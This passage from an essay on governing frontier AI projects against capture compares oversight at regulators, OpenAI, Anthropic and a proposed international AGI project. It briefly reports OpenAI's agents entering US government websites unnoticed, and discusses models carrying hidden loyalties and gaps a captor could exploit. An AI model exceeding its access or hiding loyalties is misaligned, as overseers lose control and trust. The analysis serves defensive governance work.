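Two organisations, Boeing and the FAA, were supposed to have checked the aircraft, but they were not clearly separate. Good Morning America explains that Congress had required a programme under which the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers, so Boeing employees did part of the regulator's job while Boeing paid their salaries. Business Jet Traveler reports a congressional committee's finding that one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough. The employees had the expertise for technical independence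 but were not managerially or financially independent of Boeing.

A separate payroll protects an oversight organisation's experts from the company they oversee, but their own managers can still overrule them. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the House committee's conclusion that FAA management overruled its technical staff "at the behest of Boeing".

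The committee's chairman complained that the aircraft had complied with the rules but still wasn't safe, which in NASA's terms means it had passed verification but failed validation.

AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate checks to the companies, because much of the expertise is there. If they do, the regulator should pay the checkers and have them report to it directly. It should also record every case in which a manager overrules the technical staff, and send the record to someone outside the agency.

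### 382 findings at Credit Suisse

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, supervised the bank Credit Suisse closely. Between 2018 and 2022, according to FINMA (2023), it conducted 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points requiring action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank from 2012 onwards. In March 2023, customers withdrew so much money that the authorities supported an emergency takeover of the bank by its rival UBS.

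Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that FINMA had strong powers but never used the strongest of them. FINMA says that it exhausted its legal powers, and has asked for new ones, including the power to impose fines. The Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), which announced the results of an official inquiry, blamed years of mismanagement at the bank and did not find that misconduct by the authorities caused the crisis. But it criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements.

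That relaxation is the best evidence against FINMA's defence. Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Bank Watchdog Blundered on Credit Suisse, Report Finds* (2024) reports that the relief, granted in 2017, hid the true state of the bank and delayed corrective measures. Without the relief, according to *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio*, the bank would have breached its minimum requirements in 2022. FINMA says, however, that the law obliged it to grant some exemptions that weakened the parent company.

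A supervisor of an AI project will face similar requests, perhaps to raise a computing threshold or accept a late safety test. Any exemption should expire on a fixed date and require a second organisation's approval. If a project leaves a critical finding unresolved for, say, 90 days, the supervisor should have to move to the next step on the ladder or publish its reasons for waiting.

### Shopping, gaps and leaks

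When there are several regulators, a company may look for the most lenient one. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status in 2007 to come under the Office of Thrift Supervision. Its previous regulators had begun to scrutinise its property appraisals and disapproved of some of its loans. AI companies could do the same by moving work to another country or seeking approval from a more lenient agency. Assigning each company an overseer, as the Gujarat trial did, would prevent some of this. If a company did change overseers, the old one could also keep its authority until the company had dealt with every open finding.

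Regulators that oversee the same company can obstruct each other. Washington Mutual, a $300 billion bank, answered to both the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC. A congressional investigation found that their inconsistent oversight delayed action against the bank, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. The rules for an AI project should therefore specify what happens when overseers disagree. For an irreversible step such as publishing weights, an objection from any one overseer should be enough to block it.

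Some problems can also end up being no organisation's responsibility. The Swiss inquiry found shortcomings in how the authorities responsible for financial stability shared information. In AI, one agency might track chips and another might test models before release, while nobody examines how a company uses an unreleased model. Such gaps would be easy to see if each company published a "governance map", as Rosenbacke and colleagues want, showing who holds each power, who can override them, and which body must hear about it.

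It would also show a captor whom to pressure, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. Each additional organisation could also leak secrets. If each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, five organisations would have a 9.6% chance of at least one. Overseers can reduce the risk by studying weights and security records on the project's premises and taking no copies away. They would still need to keep their notes on their own devices, so that the project could not read the notes.

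### Evaluators who answer to the president

Agencies that look independent of one another may all answer to the same person. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argue that every American government institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, including the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These agencies have good reason to look for a model's hidden loyalty to its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president or their own leaders.

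The executive branch can also put pressure on the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI developers, each worth up to $200 million. Other agencies control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company hoping for faster approvals might bias its models without being asked. Dillingham and colleagues give no example of officials planting a loyalty in a model, and civil servants can refuse or expose improper orders. But adding a fourth or fifth executive agency would do little to reduce the risk, because a president could pressure all of them.

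The main remedy Dillingham and colleagues propose is a technical team that works for Congress, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The team would test the models that officials use and report to Congress and, where possible, the public. The law would have to guarantee it deep access to those models. In an experiment they cite, auditors with a model's weights and training data found its hidden goal, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not.

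A congressional team would be weakest when the president's party controlled Congress, because the majority could cut its budget or keep it away from embarrassing subjects. Letting the minority party's leaders order a test and guaranteeing several years of funding would help. Since Congress is slow, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to start testing commercial models now. Many officials use these models too, but the tests would not cover special versions for the military or intelligence services.

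Courts do not answer to the president either, but they have to wait for someone to sue. Dillingham and colleagues recall a case about the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies, in which an appeals court ruled that the White House had engaged in unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, and never decided whether the pressure was lawful. People harmed by a hidden loyalty would find it even harder to bring a case, because they probably wouldn't know about the loyalty. Courts would be more useful for enforcing the congressional team's right to documents, or for reinstating an evaluator whom the president had dismissed unlawfully.

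The president cannot dismiss a foreign government's AI institute, and the institute could test any model on public sale. It would need cooperation from the company or the US government to test anything else. The institute's own government might also want a particular answer, either to embarrass the United States or to stay on good terms with it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, so even rivals can arrange access when both want it. A president who had captured an AI project would not want inspectors there, and could order the company to turn foreign ones away. But if the company had been letting them in for years, the refusal would be a warning to Congress and the public.

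## Boards, trusts and outside evaluators at AI companies

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a separate body chooses most or all of the company's directors, and in autumn 2026 both companies let outside evaluators work alongside their staff. Whether these arrangements would stop someone from capturing an AI project depends on who appoints and pays the overseers, how long they serve, what they see, what they can block and who can override them.

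### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors, under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The foundation's own directors choose their successors, as at many charities.

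The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is the clearest example at either company of people outside management having the power to block a decision.

Most releases, however, do not need the committee's consent. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee decides. An approved release goes ahead unless the committee halts it, so an absent committee member helps anyone who wants to release a dangerous model. The power to halt releases also does not cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, and someone trying to capture the project would probably start with those.

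The committee is only partly independent. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest in the business, since its 26% stake is worth more when the business does well. OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap between the boards by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board.

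Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He attends meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer. This is useful for an overseer because he can hear what the business is planning without being responsible for its profits.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen him for being agreeable if he said this publicly on the day he joined. But he is only one member, and his main concern is that AI will escape human control. A committee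 chosen for its expertise in that danger could still overlook an executive who controls the AI and misuses it.

The committee's decisions are not public, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how it uses its power, including whether it has ever delayed a model. There is also no known limit on how long committee members may serve.

### Five days in November 2023

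On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The dismissal did not last, even though four of the six directors were enough to approve it and nobody could formally overrule them.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board named two interim chief executives in three days and gave the public no specific example of what Altman had done. Four days after the dismissal, he agreed to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

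This was probably not a case of safety overseers losing to someone trying to capture the company. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened, and that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. But the episode does show that a vote has little effect if the overseers can't keep the company running afterwards. The board had the legal authority, but Altman's side had the support of the staff, the investors and the supplier of the chips.

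The directors had also been short of information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board with so little information finds it hard to build a case, and even harder to persuade 770 people of it over a weekend. Before dismissing a chief executive, overseers would do well to have a successor who has agreed to serve, a written account of their reasons ready to publish the same day, and some idea of what the main suppliers will do.

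Employees' refusal to cooperate is usually a check on a project's leaders, but here it protected a leader from his overseers. As AI takes over more of the work, a revolt like this will be less of a threat, so a board may find it easier to remove a chief executive, and the chief executive will find it easier to ignore the staff.

### Anthropic's trust before the share offering

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The body holds a special class of shares, called Class T, which bring no profits and exist so that the trustees can elect directors.

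According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. In case the experiment went wrong, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement, and the required supermajority would grow over time.

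By 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out who held each seat shortly before the offering. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

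Because of that vacancy, the trust lost its majority. With three directors on each side, the board could tie, and the chief executive then had the casting vote unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least five months the trust controlled the board only on paper. This happened because the trustees hadn't filled the seat. Nobody had to block an appointment, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization.

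The trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees would therefore hear of a sale or handover in time to ask their directors to oppose it, but the right to notice wouldn't help against an insider who secretly copies the model's weights.

loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, so outsiders could not rule out that the trust had promised to appoint directors in a particular way. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* called the trust innovative but said it operated in "near-total opacity". The trustees do address the public at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), where they have about two pages of commentary in a document that the company wrote.

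### What the offering changed

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public closed on 20 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before such a sale, sets out the new structure. The trust still elects a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a new Class F share, which has 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Another class, for employees other than the founders, votes only on a few specified matters.

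According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the founders' share alone is enough to elect three of the seven directors, however those who bought shares in November vote. The trust elects the other four, so neither group can choose the whole board.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a majority of the founders must agree how to vote the Class F share, or its votes follow those of the public shareholders. With seven founders, four must agree, which is a reasonable rule for joint approval. But the share lapses only after there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two of them could control 50.1% of the vote, and two of the present seven, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. A safer rule would keep the requirement at four even as founders leave.

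The trust has less control over one of its four board seats than over the others. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one "designated" seat and put the decision to an employee vote. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct.

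The majority depends on this seat. Suppose the founders' three directors oppose a motion to dismiss the chief executive. The motion then passes only if all four of the trust's directors vote for it. If each does so with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that it passes is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If one of the trust's seats is empty, the motion can get at most three votes out of six.

A trust that wanted to replace a hesitant designated director could need Anthropic's staff to approve the change in a vote. The staff might side with management, since they own shares and work for the people the trust would be challenging. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive. But if someone had captured the trustees, the employee vote might be the only thing that kept that person from taking the board. The vote is therefore a better defence against a captured trust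 than against a popular chief executive. Holding it by secret ballot under an outside body would help.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree. That protects the trust from a single executive, but would not protect it from a united company, which OpenAI's board faced.

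### What the trustees can do, and for how long

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trust acts through its directors, but that process is slow and may not cover the most important decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires Anthropic to defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model.

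Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Anthropic had earlier said they did this "in consultation with" the company.

The trust's one-year renewable terms are close to the opposite of the single long term that works best for auditors. A trustee who wants to stay must keep the goodwill of colleagues every year, and they can drop someone who annoys them within months without having to explain a dismissal. Three corrupt trustees out of five could also keep control indefinitely by letting the other two go when their terms ended, choosing the replacements, and renewing one another. Five-year terms that end in different years, with an outside body nominating at least some candidates, would make this much harder.

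In practice, the trust's membership has changed often. When Anthropic introduced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee, it also announced that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, who had served since the trust's founding, had finished their terms. By October 2026 Cuéllar was not among the four trustees that Lichtenberg listed, and the fifth seat was empty. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Shah, remained. Anyone trying to capture the trust would have had trouble cultivating this group for long, but the other three trustees may depend heavily on Shah's experience.

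Christiano was another of the original trustees and left for a government job in 2024. This is not improper, but it illustrates how few people are available for these posts. If the same small circle supplies the trustees of one company, the safety committee of another and the evaluators of both, a belief or loyalty they share could cause oversight to fail across the industry.

The current trustees come mainly from outside AI. Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This may matter less for preventing capture, because someone who has run a central bank will have seen powerful people try to get round the rules. The trustees would still need independent technical staff to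 tell them whether a model had a hidden loyalty.

Anthropic says its trustees have no financial interest in the company, which removes the most obvious reason to go easy on it. Investors and suppliers can still exert financial pressure in other ways. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, though Zinner explains that their shares carry no vote on general matters. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either. Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts that determine when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses the rent, and the company has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power. Zinner finds no evidence that a supplier has used these contracts to put pressure on Anthropic.

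### Evaluators who work inside

Directors can't stop a problem that nobody reports to them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently given outsiders a closer view by letting in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but belong to another organisation. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in mid-November and describes agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside them.

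| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Access similar to an employee's | Whatever falls within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Can they publish? | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, independently |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| What they can stop | Nothing | Nothing |

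Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for a regulator that can issue orders, and they move on after a few years. METR can only report what it finds, and there is no known limit on how long its staff may stay at Anthropic.

METR's terms at Anthropic are better in one important respect than the terms at OpenAI, where an agreed scope lets the company decide in advance what nobody will look at. An agreed scope can also weaken oversight by giving each evaluator a different part of the company to examine. Suppose each of four evaluators has a 50% chance of noticing a hidden loyalty in the material it examines. If all four examine everything and succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all miss the loyalty is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each examines a separate quarter of the company, only one of them could find it, and the chance of missing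 it is 50%. Anthropic has the opposite problem, because it gives METR deep access but gives its other evaluators less access and weaker publication rights.

Narrow redactions should do less harm than the sweeping ones that Pistillo and colleagues described, but the company still decides which redactions to request. A referee who works for neither side could read the full report and confirm that each redaction protects a genuine secret. The referee could also limit how long the report can be delayed, since it is of limited help once the model has been in use for four months.

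These evaluators can catch problems that a company misses. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of 2026. OpenAI didn't notice, but researchers at Transluce did, months before OpenAI gave them access. This was AI misbehaviour rather than capture, but a captor would also rely on the company's own monitors missing problems or keeping them quiet.

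METR now works inside both companies, so its staff can compare them and notice if one has weaker controls. But a mistake in METR's methods, or pressure on METR, could affect both at once. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire is a business, and AI developers are likely customers for its products. Neither AI developer has adopted the common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

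### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

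The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about who may send what to outsiders, and someone can break them for good reasons. But a company that wanted to silence people could find a broken rule in the records of almost anyone who shares sensitive results for work. An outsider can't tell which happened here without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI's agreement with METR five weeks later is some evidence that OpenAI was not trying to keep METR out, although the agreement also gave OpenAI a say over what METR examines.

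Whatever the reason, other employees now know that contact with an evaluator can end in dismissal. The simplest remedy is a written rule, agreed with each evaluator, that lists what staff may always tell that evaluator. A company could also let its safety committee or trust review the dismissal of anyone who works with evaluators before the dismissal takes effect. Five employees who each have a 30% chance of reporting a plot are a strong deterrent, because the probability that nobody reports it is only 17%. If they think they will lose their jobs for reporting it and each one's chance falls to 5%, that probability rises to 77%.

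### What the companies have promised

The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly detailed by the industry's standards. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

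Several of the gaps would help someone trying to capture a project. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

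The study assessed companies' written policies, so low scores don't necessarily mean bad practice. A company might do more or less than it promises, and the policies may have changed in the year since. Still, written policies matter because they let an overseer prove that someone has broken them.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every point of risk governance would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. This was the widest such gap in the study, and it suggests that companies could make a lot of progress by adopting practices that already exist. They could divide authority mostly by deciding to do so, without the new science needed to detect a hidden loyalty.

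California requires large developers to publish these policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

The federal government has asked for less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and around 20 executives and investors signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It encourages companies to put internal controls on training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. According to Görgen, who is highly critical of the deal, Mark Zuckerberg explained that this committee is each company's own board of directors.

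The pledge would therefore do little against a captor who controls the board. No public authority receives the reports. The Speaker of the House mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not specify any. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do. The audits could be valuable if boards published them or shared them with evaluators, and nothing in the pledge prevents that.

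OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been discussing a shared standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. A body run by several rivals is harder for one chief executive to capture than a single company's board. But all the members would gain from lenient rules, so outsiders should hold enough seats to block a decision.

### Meta's Oversight Board

An older experiment of this kind in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which Facebook, now called Meta, set up in 2020 to hear appeals about posts it had removed or left up. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust so that the board's income didn't depend on pleasing the company each year. Members may serve up to three terms of three years each, and the trustees may not remove them because of how they rule.

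Meta must obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. On wider policy the board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer but may reject. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, is sceptical of the project as a whole but finds that the board achieved meaningful independence, provided information about processes that had been completely hidden, and won some real reforms. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, recommend the model to other technology companies. They co-chair the board, so they are hardly neutral, but Douek's assessment supports part of their case.

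Facebook's Oversight Board has had trouble getting information from the company. When it considered the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven. Later that year the board criticised Facebook for not being fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. Overseers of an AI company need the right to inspect its records themselves, and METR's staff at Anthropic come closer to having that right than the board does.

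Meta also kept the largest decisions for itself. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Oversight Board later complained that it had done so hastily and outside its normal procedure. An AI company could let an independent board make the final decision on many small questions, such as which users to ban, while keeping control of training runs and the model specification. Such a board would do almost nothing to prevent capture, however impressive its record looked.

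Appeals after the event suit social media better than AI, because Meta can restore a post a month later but an AI company can't retrieve weights it has published. An AI company could still copy how Meta funds its Oversight Board. A few hundred million dollars in an irrevocable trust would pay for evaluators for years, and would be a small expense for a company that has just raised more than $100 billion.

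### Which defences exist

The table sorts the public arrangements at the two companies by what they would do against a captor.

| Defence | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers outside management choose directors | Exists, but the two boards overlap | Exists, with one of four seats open to challenge |
| Overseers can halt a release | Exists | Partial: only through the board |
| Overseers must consent to training runs, changes to the specification and internal use | None known | None known |
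| Protection against copying the weights | None known that involves the foundation | Partial: two people control access, and the trust had a right to notice of transfers |
| Overseers have no stake in profits | Partial: the foundation owns 26% | Exists for trustees |
| Limits on how long overseers serve | None known | Absent for trustees |
| Outside evaluators see inside | Partial: within agreed scopes | Exists for METR, partial for others |
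| Outside evaluators can publish | Partial | Partial |
| Outside evaluators can stop something | Absent | Absent |

The people with power at these companies are mostly not the ones with the most information. OpenAI's committee can halt a release and Anthropic's trust can change the board, but both meet only occasionally and get much of their information from management. The outside evaluators see far more but can't stop anything. Neither company has said publicly what must happen when an evaluator finds something serious.

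Connecting evaluators to overseers would take only a page of rules. An embedded evaluator could have the right to bring a finding to the committee or the trust without going through the chief executive. The planned release or training run would then pause until the overseers voted, within perhaps 14 days, and they would publish the result. Anthropic would have to give its trustees the power to impose such a pause, which they don't now have, and OpenAI would have to extend its committee's power over releases to cover training and internal use. Both companies would also need to keep the seats on these bodies filled.

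## Voting and control in an international AI project

A company's board or trustees can do little against a government that decides to take over the company. If several governments owned an AI project together, each could check the others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes such a project in enough detail to work out who could outvote whom. The design borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite network. The author presents the design as a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

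### Nine founding countries

The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

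Voting power would depend on ownership. The US would own 52%, and the other eight founders would own a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the model specification, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

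Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives two reasons for fixed, unequal votes. If votes followed population, a country could use advanced AI to add citizens, perhaps digital ones, and take control. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times the US's voting power per person, and the US would be unlikely to join on those terms.

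### Who could outvote whom

If all the shares carry votes, the US wins every ordinary vote, because everyone else together has only 48%. It can also block any major decision, but to pass one it needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote and the support of five other founders. All eight other founders together would bring the total to 67%, barely above two-thirds, so the US would usually need support from outside the founding group too.

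Selling the 23% to companies would remove this need, because company shares carry no votes. The US would then have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the vote.

| Share of votes | All shares vote | Companies own the 23% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 67.5% |
| Other eight founders | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 13.0% |
| Countries that buy shares | 23% | 0% |

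The US reaches two-thirds of the votes once 22 of the 100 points carry no vote. If unsold shares don't count, it would have more than two-thirds from the start. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. If it doesn't, the US would have 77.6% of the votes once companies owned the 23%.

With the US holding two-thirds of the votes, only the count of founders limits its control over major decisions. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that count and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so a US government with 67.5% could amend the treaty by itself. The treaty should include the count of founders and measure two-thirds against all shares, so that selling shares to companies doesn't increase anyone's voting power.

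The next table assumes that the count of founders applies and that companies own the 23%.

| Group | Pass an ordinary decision | Pass a major decision | Block a major decision | Decrypt the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| US and five other founders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four founders without the US | No | No | Yes | No |
| All eight founders without the US | No | No | Yes | Yes |

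Any four founders can block the US, because that leaves only five to agree, which is too few. The four chip-making countries are just enough to do this, and so are the four English-speaking allies.

Suppose a US president wants to change the model specification to favour the president personally, and each of the other eight governments has a 30% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five agree is 5.8%. But most of them depend on the US for their defence. If there is also a 20% chance that a single threat to withdraw protection would make all eight agree, the president's chance of success rises to about 25%. Adding more founders that depend on the same protection would do little to reduce this risk.

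### Decisions the US could take alone

The list of major decisions omits starting a training run and appointing or dismissing the project's managers and inspectors. A two-thirds vote would set a scaling policy (rules about the precautions required as models become more capable), but the managers who apply it could be chosen by the US. It is also unclear whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project. A president could therefore fill the project with loyal managers and have them use a powerful model privately before any vote on a major decision. Treating training runs, appointments and internal use as major decisions would slow the project but close most of this gap.

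Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so if the US broke the treaty, it could use its votes to block any action in response. A country accused of a breach should lose its vote on whether to act, although the US might refuse to join under such a rule.

The votes also give governments limited control over what happens inside the company that does the work. Forethought wants the model specification to rule out loyalty to any one country or person. Even if all nine governments approved that text, a few engineers could still train a hidden loyalty into the model. An international project would therefore need the same separation of duties and outside testing as a company.

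### Keys and shutdown switches

The proposal adds physical safeguards against the US. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founders a piece of the key, with six pieces needed to decrypt them. Any six of the other eight founders could then decrypt the model without American consent. They would also have machines to run it on, because half the project's computing power would be outside the US.

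This doesn't match the voting rule, under which the US can veto a release of the weights. The project could fix this by splitting the key in two, giving one part to the US and dividing the other so that any five of the eight could rebuild it. Decryption would then require the US and five others, as a major vote does. But the US could lock everyone out by withholding its part. Under either arrangement, the keys protect stored weights much better than the weights of a running model.

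Leaders of all the founding countries would also have switches that shut down the data centres. If any one of them could do this alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so for a bad reason, the chance of at least one bad shutdown in any given year would be 17%. Forethought suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only those. This would limit the damage from a reckless government, but a founder with few chips could do little to stop the US.

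### What happened to Intelsat

In the early 1960s the US had the technology and money to build a satellite network by itself. It chose to share control, partly to win support in developing countries during the Cold War, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1964 the US formed Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so the US had to win over at least some Europeans. If members couldn't agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.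 An AI project could use the same rule for budgets, but using it for releasing weights would be a mistake, because someone trying to capture the project could wait 60 days for the lower threshold.

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. This may be because the rules pushed the US to compromise, or because the members rarely disagreed about anything important. There is better evidence that the US kept its promise to renegotiate the first agreement. Under the new one, which took effect in 1973, its share of the vote could not exceed 40%. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, also lost that role. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental organisation until 2001, when its members privatised it under pressure from competitors.

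The US would have gained far less by breaking the agreement than it might by seizing AGI. It could not have used telephone satellites to overpower the other members, and the satellites were useless without ground stations in those members' countries. Everyone also expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the US gave up little by promising to share more power later, whereas its lead in AGI might grow.

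The timing of a new agreement therefore matters. Forethought proposes replacing the project's first treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But it also argues that if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Five years after AGI, the other members might have no bargaining power left. They should renegotiate before the project reaches AGI, under a rule that training stops if the talks fail.

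### Britain's consent to the atomic bomb

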